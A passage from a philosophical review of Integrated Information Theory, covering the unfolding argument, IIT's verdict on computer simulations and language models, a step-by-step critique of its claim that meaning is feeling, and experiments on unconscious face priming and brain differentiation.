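Suppose a network has to report whether a light was on at any of three steps. A recurrent network can do it with one unit that sends its state back to itself and stays on once it has come on. A feedforward network can use three units in a row. The first comes on if the light is on at the first step. The second comes on if the first was on or if the light is on at the second step, and the third works the same way. The two networks give the same answer for all eight possible sequences, but no signal in the feedforward network returns to a unit it has already passed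 through.

Unfolding a larger network means making a copy of it for each step, so a network of 100 units running for 1,000 steps would become one of 100,000 units. The two networks are equivalent only for as many steps as there are copies, which is enough for any experiment of known length. More generally, mathematicians have proved that feedforward networks with enough units can approximate any input-output function as closely as we like.

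The argument has four premises:

1. Scientists who study consciousness rely on physical measurements, which they interpret with the help of people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function unless it measures what goes on inside them.
4. Scientists can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because how the brain relates to consciousness is what they are trying to find out.

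If IIT's proponents accept that the feedforward system is conscious, their theory is false, but if they say it is unconscious, no experiment could show whether they are right. Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT, and any other theory that identifies consciousness with a certain causal structure, is either false or unscientific.

They imagine a surgeon replacing the parts of someone's brain that process sound with a feedforward implant that sends the rest of the brain exactly the same signals as the original tissue did. The patient still reports enjoying music and does as well as before on every hearing test. But according to IIT, much of what the patient used to experience on hearing a sound may be gone.

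The argument applies to the content of experience as well as its presence. Doerig and colleagues describe how to insert a recurrent network into a feedforward one and add feedforward layers that cancel its effect on the output. The inserted network could have whatever cause-effect structure IIT identifies with the smell of ham. The whole system would then report seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it was smelling ham.

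### Being and doing

IIT's proponents accept that functionally equivalent systems can differ in consciousness and do not regard this as a defect. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that consciousness is a matter of "being" rather than "doing", so no test of what a system does could settle whether it is conscious. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post about a published defence of IIT, reports that the theory's defenders accuse Doerig and colleagues of assuming behaviourism or functionalism from the start. They also think it is fair to use what we know about the human brain's internal structure when comparing a person with an unfamiliar system.

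This reply amounts to rejecting, or at least limiting, the fourth premise. Scientists can't begin by assuming that recurrent activity indicates consciousness, but they might later find evidence that it does. Marshall and colleagues describe IIT's strategy as testing the theory on healthy adults, who can say what they experience, and then extending it to cases where reports are missing or unreliable. Scientists often reason this way about things they can't check directly.

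The human evidence may support more than one theory, because in people the brain's structure and function usually change together. Doerig and colleagues suggest that a waking brain has high integrated information because recurrent networks need fewer neurons and less energy than feedforward ones, and the skull limits the brain's size. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on function would therefore expect the same measurements in waking and sleeping people as IIT does. The two theories disagree about the unfolded brain, which the human data don't directly test.

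Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, add that IIT makes consciousness epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effects. They argue that reports about experience would have been the same without the experience, so we can't trust them, including those that IIT's axioms rely on.

That goes too far. A mechanical pump could replace a heart without changing the circulation, but hearts still affect the circulation. If an experience is identical to a brain's causal structure, the experience helps produce what that brain's owner says about it, even if a different structure could have produced the same words. Still, the argument shows that someone with an unfolded brain would endorse IIT's axioms as sincerely as anyone else and, according to IIT, would be wrong.

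Purely functional theories have a difficulty of their own. In earlier work, Kanai and Ma defined a functional state by everything a system would go on to do. Two internal states *x* and *y* count as the same state if and only if

output(*x*, *w*) = output(*y*, *w*) for every possible sequence of inputs *w*.

For example, if a drinks machine charges three coins, all the physical conditions in which it needs exactly one more coin could count as one state. The machine's possible behaviour determines which conditions count as the same state, so nobody has to interpret them. But a giant table that listed the right output for every sequence of inputs would have the same functional states as a person who behaved the same way. If consciousness depended only on those states, the table would be conscious too.

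Kanai and Ma now consider this definition incomplete. They think it should also include how changing any relevant internal part would affect the others, since this can distinguish the person from both the table and an unfolded network. The fuller definition is more plausible, but it exposes their view to the unfolding argument as well. If internal mechanisms matter to consciousness in their own right, two systems could differ in consciousness without differing in anything they say or do.

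### A computer that simulates four units

An unfolded brain would be impossibly large, but a computer that simulates a brain is easier to imagine. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) worked out what IIT implies for a very small version of such a computer. It has 117 units and, like ordinary computers, stores its program in memory. The system it simulates has four units, P, Q, R and S, which can each be on or off.

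Marshall and colleagues explain how it works:

1. Four data registers hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S.
2. Other registers hold the program, which specifies the next state for each of the 16 possible states of the four units.
3. A component called a multiplexer uses the current state to select the correct next state from the program.
4. A buffer holds the result until a clock allows the data registers to change.

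The computer takes eight of its own updates to simulate one update of the four units, but it goes through exactly the same sequence of states. With a different program, it can simulate a different four-unit system.

When Findlay and colleagues applied IIT to both systems, the four original units formed a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole had a φₛ of zero and broke up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. They then replaced the four-unit system with one that follows a simple rule known as Rule 110. The new system had a very different cause-effect structure, but the computer simulating it still had only small, simple structures, much like its earlier ones.

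The comparison shows that IIT sharply separates meaning from computation. On a computational view, the registers for P, Q, R and S could have the same meaning as the units they simulate. According to IIT, the four-unit system as a whole has a meaning that the computer doesn't reproduce, and changing the simulation hardly affects what little meaning the computer's parts have. Marshall and colleagues say the same would be true of a computer large enough to simulate a brain, because its signals would still have to pass through a few bottlenecks.

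Findlay and colleagues did their calculation before IIT's definition of intrinsic information changed. Under the new definition, a system whose next state is certain scores zero. If the four original units follow their rules without error, they would presumably now score zero too, at least when we describe them as four units. Marshall and colleagues plan to build some randomness into both systems in future comparisons.

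Tononi and Koch had already argued that simulating a brain would not produce consciousness. In *Consciousness* (2014), they point out that a computer simulation of a giant star does not bend space-time around the machine. This analogy assumes the point at issue, that consciousness is more like gravity than like addition. A simulated calculator really does add, so if consciousness is more like addition, a simulated brain could be conscious.

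Kanai and Ma give two reasons for doubting IIT's verdict on the computer. One is that Findlay and colleagues analyse it in terms of its hardware components, the units an engineer would choose. Kanai and Ma think the computer's own organisation might be clearer with combinations of components as the units. If someone flipped the register for P, for instance, the simulation's later states would change just as the original system's would if P were flipped. At the level of registers, the two systems seem to share a lot of causal organisation.

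Marshall and colleagues, who are proponents of IIT, say that the computer fails to reproduce the original structure even when larger units are considered. This is partly because IIT requires a large unit to be integrated itself, and the computer's natural units do not line up with the functions it performs. Their position is consistent, but a functionalist has no independent reason to accept IIT's requirement.

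Kanai and Ma's other objection concerns exclusion, under which small complexes in the hardware could prevent the simulation from having an experience of its own. They allow that a system could be conscious at several levels at once. They claim only that the verdict on simulations depends on exclusion, not that they have shown exclusion to be false.

They also offer a theorem that a simulation with the same relevant causal organisation as a brain has the same conscious properties, *provided that* those properties depend only on such organisation. They acknowledge that this follows almost directly from their definitions, but it makes the dispute more specific, since anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious has to say what it lacks. IIT's proponents would say that it lacks a large complex, and functionalists would ask why that matters.

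*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) argues against IIT's opposition to functionalism using variations on a familiar thought experiment in which a brain is gradually replaced. Suppose surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that respond exactly as the neurons did. IIT allows in principle for a conscious silicon brain, so the experience could survive if the parts are connected as the neurons were. Now suppose instead that one central computer gradually takes over the work of all the neurons. The person would behave as before, but according to IIT their experience would shrink or break up at some stage, and they would never be able to mention it.

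Many people find this hard to believe. IIT's proponents can answer that the ability to mention something is a function, and that they never expected consciousness to follow function in every possible system. That answer is also consistent, but it implies that someone could sincerely describe a rich experience and be almost entirely mistaken.

### Language models

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns to predict text and usually receives further training to make its answers more useful. The accounts of meaning imply very different things about its internal states.

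On the correspondence view, a state that reliably occurs when a text is about foxes carries information about foxes, at least if the texts themselves do. But the state corresponds more directly to words such as "fox" and "vixen". The same problem arises for the cat's cell, whose burst corresponds both to an edge in the world and to a line on the retina.

Shea's version of teleosemantics allows content to come from learning or design, so training could give the model's states functions and therefore meanings. Those meanings would depend on what explains the model's success. If training rewarded only good predictions of text, a state might represent something about text. If it also rewarded true answers about foxes, there would be a better case that some states represent foxes.

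Of these accounts, conceptual role semantics is the most favourable to language models if the roles are purely internal. A model that reliably infers "female fox" and "mammal" from "vixen", even in unfamiliar sentences, has at least part of the role that the concept plays in a person. If the roles must include perception and action, a model that handles only text has much less of them, and connecting it to a camera or a robot would make a real difference. Lässig's results suggest that a trained network's internal relations could also narrow down what its states stand for, but Lässig tested small image classifiers and does not claim that they are conscious.

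None of these accounts requires the model to feel anything. Functionalist theories of consciousness set further conditions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* notes that conventional computers could probably meet some of them, such as having mechanisms that select information and distribute it for further processing. Kanai and Ma think that whether a digital system has the organisation consciousness requires is a question about its internal workings, which neither its fluent answers nor the fact that it runs on a computer can settle. They do not claim that any present system has that organisation.

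According to IIT, whether a model's states have meaning depends on the hardware, not on the model. A conventional computer would break up into many tiny complexes, so the model's states would have no meaning beyond the trivial meaning of each complex, whatever text the model produced. The result might be different on a neuromorphic computer, whose circuits imitate the way neurons are connected. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether such a machine would form a large complex, and they point out that even a rich cause-effect structure could be unrelated to the machine's function. The machine could then produce text about foxes while having an experience unrelated to foxes.

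## The argument that meaning is feeling, premise by premise

IIT's verdicts on computers and unfolded brains rest on the claim that what a state means is how it feels to the system whose state it is. The theory's proponents argue for this claim in several places without setting the argument out in steps. A reconstruction from the papers by Zaeemzadeh and Tononi and by Albantakis and colleagues would go like this:

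1. An experience has a meaning for its subject, here and now, whoever is watching.
2. Codes, correspondence, functions and computations give a state meaning only by reference to something beyond the present experience.
3. So none of them is the meaning that the experience has for its subject.
4. The cause-effect structure of the subject's complex accounts in full for how the experience feels.
5. So the meaning is that structure.

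The argument has a gap between step 4, which concerns how an experience feels, and step 5, which concerns what it means. The conclusion follows only if the meaning of an experience is its feeling. IIT's proponents say this, but it is the claim that most needs an argument. The simplest fix is to state in step 1 that the meaning an experience has for its subject is what the subject feels.

It also doesn't follow that the structure is the experience just because it accounts for the experience in full. A key and a lamp can account in full for the shape of a shadow without being the shadow. IIT's proponents would answer that if the structure accounts for every property of the experience, there is no reason to think the experience is anything more.

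### How an experience feels and what it is about

Step 1 is hard to deny on a modest reading. When Alice sees her house on fire, something is present to her, and she doesn't need anybody to interpret it. It is less obvious that how this feels is all her experience means.

Feeling and aboutness seem to be closely connected. The philosopher Adam Pautz, a critic of IIT, argues that experiences have content built into them. His example, in *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?* (2019), is seeing a tomato, where the content is roughly that a red, somewhat bulgy thing is directly in front of you. Nobody could have that experience without it seeming to them that something round was there. David Papineau disagrees. He thinks we could completely describe the nature of the experience by saying which neurons fire, when and how strongly, without using the word "round". Pautz replies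 that this goes against what the experience is like, and he seems to be right, because a description that never mentioned roundness would leave out something that anyone looking at a tomato could tell us.

But the content that comes with the feeling is general. Suppose a woman is looking at a tomato from her garden, and while she blinks a friend swaps it for an identical one from a shop. Her experience feels the same, but the thought "that one came from my garden" would be true before the blink and false after it, because she is now thinking about a different tomato.

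Negro suggests that IIT's proponents could respond by using the distinction between sense and reference from the philosophy of language. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it in different ways, so they differ in sense. On Negro's reading of IIT, the way something is present to the subject is the genuine meaning, and a cause-effect structure at best "quasi-refers" to things in the world. This response is consistent, but it weakens the conclusion, because someone who thinks that correspondence or biological function determines what a state refers to could accept it.

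There may also be feelings that are not about anything, such as a headache or a vague gloom. Albantakis and colleagues accept that experiences need not refer to anything beyond the subject. In IIT, the gloom still has a meaning because it has a cause-effect structure. Meaning in this sense therefore includes states that are about nothing, and it does not determine which tomato a state is about. The rival accounts are mostly attempts to explain aboutness, so step 3 may show only that they are theories of something other than meaning in IIT's sense.

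### Whether content explains feeling or feeling explains content

Philosophers who agree that feeling and content go together still disagree about which explains the other. According to representationalism, seeing a tomato feels as it does because the brain represents something red and round, in whatever way consciousness requires. According to phenomenal intentionality theory, the experience is about something red and round because of how it feels. Separatism, which Negro describes as the traditional view, treats feeling and content as independent.

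Negro points out that most neuroscientific theories of consciousness take representationalism for granted. In global workspace theory, a representation becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems that can use it. In higher-order theories, it becomes conscious when the brain forms a further representation of it, and in recurrent processing theory, when signals about it feed back to earlier stages. These theories all assume a representation and explain what makes it conscious. Correspondence, teleosemantics or conceptual role semantics must then explain why it has its content.

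Dretske and the philosopher Michael Tye worked out a detailed version of representationalism. On their view, the redness we experience is a way that surfaces reflect light, and we experience it by having a brain state whose biological function is to indicate that property. Smells, similarly, are types of chemical. The view has considerable appeal because it would explain feeling in terms of things we can understand without mentioning consciousness.

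Pautz thinks the evidence is against it, because very similar chemicals often smell very different. Similarities between smells correspond better to similarities in brain activity. In one study he cites, R-limonene produced a pattern of activity in part of the smell cortex that was more like the pattern for citral than the one for R-carvone, and people also judged its smell to be more like citral's. A representationalist could answer that the sense of smell functions to sort chemicals in ways that matter to an animal, which need not be the ways that matter to a chemist. But the representationalist would have to work out this answer in detail before it could explain the particular similarities people report.

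Negro argues that IIT is a form of phenomenal intentionality theory, so evidence for IIT should raise our confidence in phenomenal intentionality theory. The argument is conditional, since Negro does not try to show that IIT is true. Its main points are that IIT derives its account of meaning from its account of consciousness and implies that everything with genuine content is conscious. Negro calls the resulting view "structuralist" because content depends on how a system's parts are causally related. In conceptual role semantics, by contrast, content depends on a state's role in the system's reasoning.

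The comparison is helpful, but IIT fits the description imperfectly. If meaning, feeling and cause-effect structure are one thing, none of them can explain another the way a cause explains its effect. Negro gives consciousness priority because IIT starts with the properties of experience and derives the physical requirements from them. But that is the order in which Tononi built the theory, and things in the world need not depend on one another in the same order. Negro also uses "meaning", "content" and "intentionality" for the same property, whereas IIT's proponents allow meaning without aboutness.

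### Here and now

Step 2 is true of codes. A dot followed by a dash means A in Morse code only because people agreed that it would. On accounts based on correspondence or biological function, meaning also depends on something beyond the present experience, either the environment or the past, but nobody has to assign it. Meaning is then observer-independent even though it is not internally fixed.

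Whether this conflicts with step 1 depends on what "here and now" means. A woman can be a widow here and now, whoever is watching, because of something that happened in another country ten years ago. Similarly, Alice's experience could have its meaning now because of what happened earlier to her or her ancestors. Step 1 rules this out only if it means that what is here now *fixes* the meaning, and a defender of teleosemantics has no reason to accept that as a premise.

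IIT's proponents could reply that being a widow is not a feeling. If the meaning is wholly present to Alice, they might say, nothing absent could help determine what it is. Many philosophers would agree that nothing absent helps determine how her experience feels, although Dretske did not, as his verdict on Swampman shows. But this extends to the meaning only if the meaning is the feeling. Steps 2 and 3 will therefore persuade people who already think that meaning is feeling, but give everyone else little reason to accept it.

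Computation fits step 2 worst. On the purely internal version of conceptual role semantics, a state's role lies entirely within the system. That role includes what the state would lead to in other circumstances, but a cause-effect structure also depends on what would happen if the system were in other states.

### A case of mistaken identity

Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2021) make the most direct attack on step 4 in *The integrated information theory of consciousness*. They say that Φ measures how effectively a network with varied parts achieves "global information transfer", and that Tononi has mistaken this property for consciousness. They argue that IIT must therefore attribute consciousness to large electrical power grids, networks of genes that regulate one another, some circuit boards and social networks. They think a better theory would treat the cortex's combination of variety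 and integration as serving a function, and would look for consciousness elsewhere.

*IIT, half masked and half disfigured* (Tononi, Boly and colleagues, 2022) replies that a cause-effect structure has nothing to do with information transfer, and that IIT allows only select physical systems to be conscious. The paper is right about information transfer. As the pair of copying units showed, rewiring a system can reduce its system integrated information, φₛ, to zero without changing the Shannon information it carries. But this doesn't answer the charge, because we can ask of any quantity why it should be identical to consciousness. People accept that water is H₂O because facts about the molecules explain why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt as it does. IIT would need similar success in explaining features of consciousness.

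The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related objection in 2014. He argued that if a new definition of temperature made ice hotter than boiling water, this would be a sign that the definition was about something else, rather than a surprising discovery about heat. Tononi had accepted that a large enough square grid of simple logic gates would be conscious. Under the version of Φ they were discussing, a grid of *n* gates would have a Φ of about √*n*, so a million gates would have a Φ of about 1,000, and engineers could exceed the value of any brain by adding more. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson treated this as IIT's equivalent of hot ice. He also thought it was inconsistent to count IIT's conclusion that the cerebellum is unconscious as a success. If common sense can't tell us that a mesh of wires feels nothing, it is unclear how anyone knows that the cerebellum has no separate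 experience of its own.

Tononi replied that science often overturns common sense, as when it showed that the Earth goes round the Sun. Pautz also thinks that strange predictions would not rule out IIT if it fitted the human evidence and was more elegant than its rivals. That seems reasonable, but it makes the case for IIT depend heavily on the human evidence. Cerullo (2015) invented a theory in *The Problem with Phi* to show how little this evidence favours Φ in particular. On this theory, consciousness is the amount of information that circulates in loops. Like IIT, it implies that cutting the connection between the brain's hemispheres creates two separate consciousnesses and that the cerebellum has none. Cerullo meant the theory to be trivial, though it sounds rather like recurrent processing theory, which neuroscientists take seriously.

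Under the revised 2025 definition, a grid whose gates never made errors would presumably score zero, at least with the gates as its units, but a slightly faulty one might still score well. It would be strange if a grid felt something only because its gates sometimes made errors.

### Moments not lived

Brette's commentary on the article by Merker and colleagues is titled *Does the present moment depend on the moments not lived?* That is a good question for IIT, whose 2014 version held that an experience of pure darkness is what it is because it differs from an immense number of other possible experiences. Cerullo agreed that every experience is specific, but found nothing in the experience of a dark room that involved ruling out, say, blue elephants.

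Albantakis (2022), in *To be or to know?*, replies that critics have read too much psychology into this part of the theory. It requires only that an experience be specific rather than generic, not that the subject have access to any alternatives. This answers Cerullo's complaint about darkness, but IIT's description of the brain still depends on alternatives. Its measure of how strongly a state favours a particular next state involves averaging over every state the system could have been in, including states it may never enter. Brette's question therefore becomes whether a difference in what someone's neurons would have done could change their experience, even if everything the neurons actually do stays the same.

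IIT's proponents can say that causal powers exist in the present even when nothing exercises them, just as a glass is fragile now even if nobody ever drops it. This reply makes the view coherent, but it does not show that such powers affect experience. It also weakens step 2, because a defender of conceptual role semantics can likewise say that a person's readiness to infer "mammal" from "vixen" is a present power.

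### What Karl experiences

Garrett Mindt's objection is that no description of causes could account for feeling. In *The Problem with the 'Information' in Integrated Information Theory* (2017), he applies Chalmers's "structure and dynamics" argument to IIT. In outline, the argument runs:

1. A physical theory describes how things are arranged and related, and how they change.
2. From such a description we can deduce only more facts of the same kind.
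3. That an experience feels a certain way is not just a fact of that kind.
4. So no physical theory lets us deduce how an experience feels.

A defender of IIT can say that the theory does not involve this deduction, because it begins with experience and works towards the physical system. But the problem remains. Somebody who knew all the causes and effects in an unfamiliar animal's brain could still wonder whether the animal felt anything, and under IIT the only answer is to assert the identity.

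Mindt later became more sympathetic, arguing in *Not All Structure and Dynamics Are Equal* (2021) that Chalmers had only "extrinsic" structure in mind, and that IIT describes an intrinsic kind that might explain experience. Whether this argument succeeds depends on what "intrinsic" means. If it means that the parts of a system affect one another, intrinsic structure is still structure, and Chalmers's argument still seems to apply. If it means that the structure is present to a subject, it already includes the feeling it was meant to explain.

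Pautz imagines a scientist who knows every physical fact about an unfamiliar creature, Karl, and wants to work out what Karl experiences. At the time, IIT's proponents had offered the principle that similar structures go with similar experiences. If Karl had three structures, with the first more like the second than like the third, the scientist could infer that the corresponding experiences were related in the same way. But the experiences could be of two reds and a green, two greens and a red, or three smells. The scientist also could not use the principle to work out that a tone sounded twice as loud to Karl as the one before. If Karl hallucinated a blue sphere above a green triangle, the scientist could not use it to work out which colour went with which shape.

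IIT has made some progress since then. Its proponents now identify each experience with its own structure rather than defining it by what it resembles. They explain how a colour is bound to a shape by an overlap between the causes and effects that underlie each. Haun and Tononi go well beyond similarity in their account of space, where they try to explain what inclusion and connection consist of. But IIT has no account of colour or smell that is as detailed. Even a complete list matching structures to experiences would not satisfy Pautz, who points out that Newton's law of gravitation covers endless cases without a separate law for each. IIT's proponents might say that no description could tell a scientist what red is like, since knowing about a structure is different from being one. That may be true, but then "accounts in full for" means less than it seems to.

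A related difficulty concerns the amount of consciousness. The "specialised lattice" of six units had about 1,500 times the Φ of the six-unit ring. IIT implies that it has about 1,500 times as much of something, and Pautz asks what. It can't be the intensity or complexity of the experience, because Tononi says that someone staring at a blank wall can be highly conscious. It can't be how precise the content is, or how much of it the subject can use, because both have a maximum and Φ does not. Pautz compares the claim to a theory that Φ measures an undefined "bling-value".

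Pautz thinks one of IIT's predictions about feeling is false. Since every part of a complex can affect the structure, some of the theory's proponents have said that what makes vision feel like vision depends partly on how visual neurons interact with those for other senses. Taken literally, this implies that if someone loses their sense of smell after a stroke, everything will also *look* at least slightly different to them. Defenders of IIT could say the change would be too small to notice or report, which is possible but would make the prediction very hard to test.

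### Units and grain

To work out a cause-effect structure, somebody has to decide what the units are and how long a step lasts. The pair of copying units shows how much this can matter. From one step to the next, each unit copies the other with a reliability of 0.9, and under the revised definition their φₛ is 0.30. Now suppose that a scientist checks the pair only at every second step. By then A's state has gone to B and come back, so A seems to copy itself, with a reliability of

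0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The same is true of B. Judging by these probabilities, neither unit affects the other and the pair's φₛ is zero, so the scientist would conclude that the pair as a whole has no experience.

IIT replaces the scientist's choice with a rule. Of the possible sets of units and step sizes, only the combination with the highest value counts. For the pair, a single step gives a higher value than a double step. Negro describes this rule as a way to find the boundary of a conscious system without an observer's arbitrary decisions, and it does make the result independent of who measures it.

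The rule is harder to apply to a brain. Lopez and Montemayor (2025) note in *The Integrated Information Theory needs attention* that IIT is not committed in advance to any scale, and that its proponents have concentrated on neurons and groups of neurons for practical reasons. Nobody can search all the alternatives. If groups of a hundred neurons turned out to have a higher φₛ than single cells, the distinctions that make up a person's experience would differ from those a cell-by-cell analysis would give.

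The formula is also partly a matter of choice. Barrett and Mediano argue in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (2019) that if Φ is a fundamental property of physical systems, no other formula should fit IIT's axioms equally well, and Φ should always have a definite value. They describe three ways the formula of the time failed this standard. Aaronson had asked why the definition kept changing if the theory's starting points determined it. Later versions replaced the formula Barrett and Mediano criticised, but the rule for breaking ties and the 2025 revision suggest that the starting points still leave some freedom.

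The existence of competing definitions doesn't make meaning observer-relative, just as physicists' long argument over how to define temperature didn't change how hot things were. But until there is a good reason to prefer one definition, someone who accepts that a person's meaning is a cause-effect structure won't know which structure it is.

### Faces that people do not report seeing

If meaning is feeling, nothing unconscious has meaning. Blindsight seems to be a counterexample. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in one half of their visual field, yet when asked to guess what is there, they do far better than chance. Something in their brains seems to represent what is there without their experiencing it.

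Researchers can produce a similar effect in healthy people with a technique called masking. Henson, Mouchlianitis and colleagues (2008), in *Electrophysiological correlates of masked face priming*, asked volunteers to decide as quickly as possible whether a face belonged to a famous person. On each trial, the volunteers saw:

1. a mask made of several upside-down faces, for half a second;
2. a "prime" face, for 50 milliseconds;
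3. another mask, for 50 milliseconds;
4. the face they had to judge, for 700 milliseconds.

Nobody told them about the prime. It sometimes showed the same person as the final face and sometimes a different one. The two faces were always either both famous or both unknown, so the prime could not help simply by suggesting the right answer. The prime was also slightly smaller than the final face, which made it less likely that any effect came from a match between the images themselves.

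Henson and colleagues analysed data from 12 people. They responded to a familiar face 20.9 milliseconds faster on average after a prime that was the same photograph, and 12.6 milliseconds faster after a different photograph of the same person. For unknown faces, they responded only 7.4 milliseconds faster after the same photograph, which was not quite statistically significant. Electrodes on the scalp picked up two effects of repeating a face. One came 100 to 150 milliseconds after the final face appeared, for all faces. The other came after 300 to 500 milliseconds, only for familiar faces. The benefit from a different photograph suggests that the brain had registered something about who the person was, not just the pattern of light and dark.

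The volunteers may not have been completely unaware of the primes. A few had noticed an occasional flash of a face. When the researchers later told them about the primes and asked them to guess whether each was famous, they were right 56.3% of the time, slightly but significantly better than chance. Henson and colleagues estimated that a person who could not see the primes at all would still have been 14.3 milliseconds faster, but this is weak evidence, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.4. In *A direct comparison of unconscious face processing under masking and interocular suppression*, priming by hidden faces virtually disappeared once the masks were strong enough to reduce guessing to chance.

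Evidence from words is harder for IIT's proponents to dismiss. The review *Top-down modulation of unconscious 'automatic' processes* describes experiments by Kiefer in which a hidden word affected responses to another word related in meaning. People who were better at identifying the hidden words did not show larger effects. If anything, their effects were smaller, although the review warns that this correlation is difficult to interpret.

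Negro defends IIT against Henson and colleagues' result by arguing that the neurons that respond to faces might send signals to the main complex without being part of it. Or they might belong to an overlapping system that scores lower, which IIT's exclusion requirement prevents from being conscious. In either case, Negro says, their activity is about a face only for an outside observer who relates it to the volunteers' behaviour, and the content does not exist from the subject's point of view.

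The last claim is true if it means that the subject did not experience the face. But the prime made people faster because of whose face it was, and it did so before any scientist had compared the reaction times. Whatever carried that difference in the brain did not depend on an observer. Negro's defence therefore repeats the mistake in Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's use of "extrinsic", which treats everything outside the subject's experience as existing only for someone else. IIT's proponents could instead distinguish content that guides behaviour from content that the subject feels, and say that their theory concerns only the second. That would fit the experiments, but they could then no longer say that correspondence and function are theories of merely apparent meaning.

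### Beliefs and abstract thoughts

Most of what a person believes is not on their mind at any given moment. Negro's example is the belief that Wellington is the capital of New Zealand, which someone can hold for years and seldom think about. If all content is conscious, this person has no state with that content while asleep or thinking about something else.

One could say that a belief of this kind is only a readiness to have a certain conscious thought. The connections that would produce the thought are always present in the brain, so this readiness is compatible with IIT. The account fits facts that come to mind when somebody asks, but it fits less well when a man steps over a broken stair every morning while thinking about his train. His belief that the stair is broken explains why he steps over it, whether or not the thought ever occurs to him.

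Conscious thoughts raise a different problem, because some of them hardly seem to differ in how they feel. Descartes pointed out that when he tried to picture a figure with a thousand sides, he got a confused image that would have served equally well for one with ten thousand. Yet anyone can think about either figure and prove different things about them. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality theory often answer that thinking has a feeling of its own, beyond any images and silent words. Perhaps it does, and in IIT the two thoughts could differ in structure even when the images were the same. But it is hard to believe that the feeling is precise enough to distinguish a thousand sides from a thousand and one, as the thoughts do. The thinker's ability to count, calculate or defer to a definition seems to determine which number the thought is about, and conceptual role semantics appeals to abilities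 of this kind.

Negro leaves both problems for later work. They matter here because step 5 began as a claim about the meaning of experiences such as Alice's, and extending it to everything anyone believes or thinks would require further arguments.

### What makes a perception false

A straight stick half under water looks bent. We would ordinarily say that the experience is wrong because it presents a bent stick and the stick is straight. This explanation uses only the content of the experience and the facts about the stick, not what usually causes such experiences or what they evolved to do.

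If feelings have content built in, as Pautz thinks, phenomenal intentionality theory can explain error. Someone who hallucinates a tomato has an experience that would be accurate only if a red, round thing were there, and none is. The theory also avoids the disjunction problem, so it does better on this point than the correspondence view. A straight stick in water can produce the same experience as a bent stick, but the content of that experience is not "bent, or straight and in water", because the content comes from the feeling and not from its causes.

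IIT's proponents can't simply borrow the explanation. Every distinction in a cause-effect structure concerns causes and effects among units within the complex, so it is not obvious what the structure requires of a stick outside it. They would need a rule for getting from the structure to a condition that the world could meet or fail to meet. Matching does not supply one, since it measures how much structure an environment triggers and can be high for someone who sees cats as dogs.

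The best candidate for such a rule comes from the account of space. Experienced spots include and overlap one another, as do regions of real space, so a spatial experience might be accurate when the things in front of the person are related in the same way as the spots. This could work for some simple arrangements, but a structure identical to its mirror image would fit a scene and its reflection equally well. It is also unclear what the structure for "red" or "my friend" would have to resemble outside the brain.

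Lopez and Montemayor develop the problem by comparing perceptions with dreams. They say that seeing a tiger is more informative than dreaming of one, because seeing gives us details of our surroundings. In their view, a dream's false precision is disinformation and should considerably lower IIT's measure of intrinsic information, but that measure does not depend on the surroundings. They conclude that the environment must help determine how informative an experience is.

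This is not quite fair as an objection to the measure, because "information" in IIT means that an experience is specific, and a dream can be specific and wrong. But Lopez and Montemayor are right that the difference between the two tigers matters. A mistake about a real tiger could be fatal, while a mistake in a dream may only mean waking from a nightmare. We can't tell from the cause-effect structure alone which situation the person is in.

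A person can have an experience that fits a scene and still not see that scene. In an example adapted from the philosopher H. P. Grice, a man looks at a pillar in a mirror without realising that it is a reflection. Another pillar just like it stands behind the mirror, exactly where the reflected one seems to be. His experience fits the scene in front of him, but he doesn't see the pillar behind the mirror, because that pillar doesn't affect his experience. To say which pillar he sees, we have to mention what caused the experience.

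The same questions arise for Hubel and Wiesel's cat, if we suppose it was awake. When the slide's shadow crossed its retina, the cat's experience would have been accurate if it presented a dark line, and wrong if it presented a solid object with an edge there. According to IIT, the cause-effect structure in the cat's brain would have determined how the scene felt. The theory still needs to explain how that structure would determine which of the two the experience presented.

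## What brain experiments can tell between the accounts

Electrodes cannot record what a burst of activity in the visual cortex means, so experimenters have looked for situations in which the accounts predict different brain activity, behaviour or reports.

### Why a film evokes more varied activity than noise

IIT's proponents can't calculate how many different meanings a film triggers in a viewer, so they measure neurophysiological differentiation, which is how varied brain activity is across a sequence of stimuli. In a doctoral dissertation, Mayner (2023) explains this substitute with a 2016 proof that the variety of states a system can have limits its average integrated information. High integrated information therefore requires varied activity, but varied activity can occur without it. For example, a digital camera's sensor array goes through an enormous variety of states when pointed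 at television noise, but has no integrated information. The measure is useful only for a system that we already assume is integrated, and Mayner considers that assumption reasonable for an intact cortex.

Boly, Sasai and colleagues (2015), in *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation*, scanned six people with functional MRI while they watched four minutes of Charlie Chaplin's silent film *City Lights*. Each person watched the clip 30 times. They also watched, 30 times each, a version with its four-second segments in random order and a version that looked like television noise because the researchers had shuffled the pixels in every frame. The analysis had three steps:

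1. For each moment of the clip, test which of about 94,000 voxels responded consistently across the 30 viewings.
2. Record a 1 for each voxel that did and a 0 for each that did not, which gives a large table of voxels and moments.
3. Compress the table, much as a computer compresses a file. A pattern that keeps recurring takes up little space, so a table that compresses badly contains many different patterns.

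Boly and colleagues did this twice, comparing each voxel's activity first with its activity during a black screen and then with its average over the clip. They also compressed part of the pictures themselves. The brain scores below are averages, with each person's highest score set to 1.

| | Film | Scrambled film | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the pictures | 1,356 | 1,773 | 2,976 |
| Brain activity, compared with a black screen | 0.995 | 0.819 | 0.593 |
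| Brain activity, compared with its own average | 1 | 0.474 | 0.051 |

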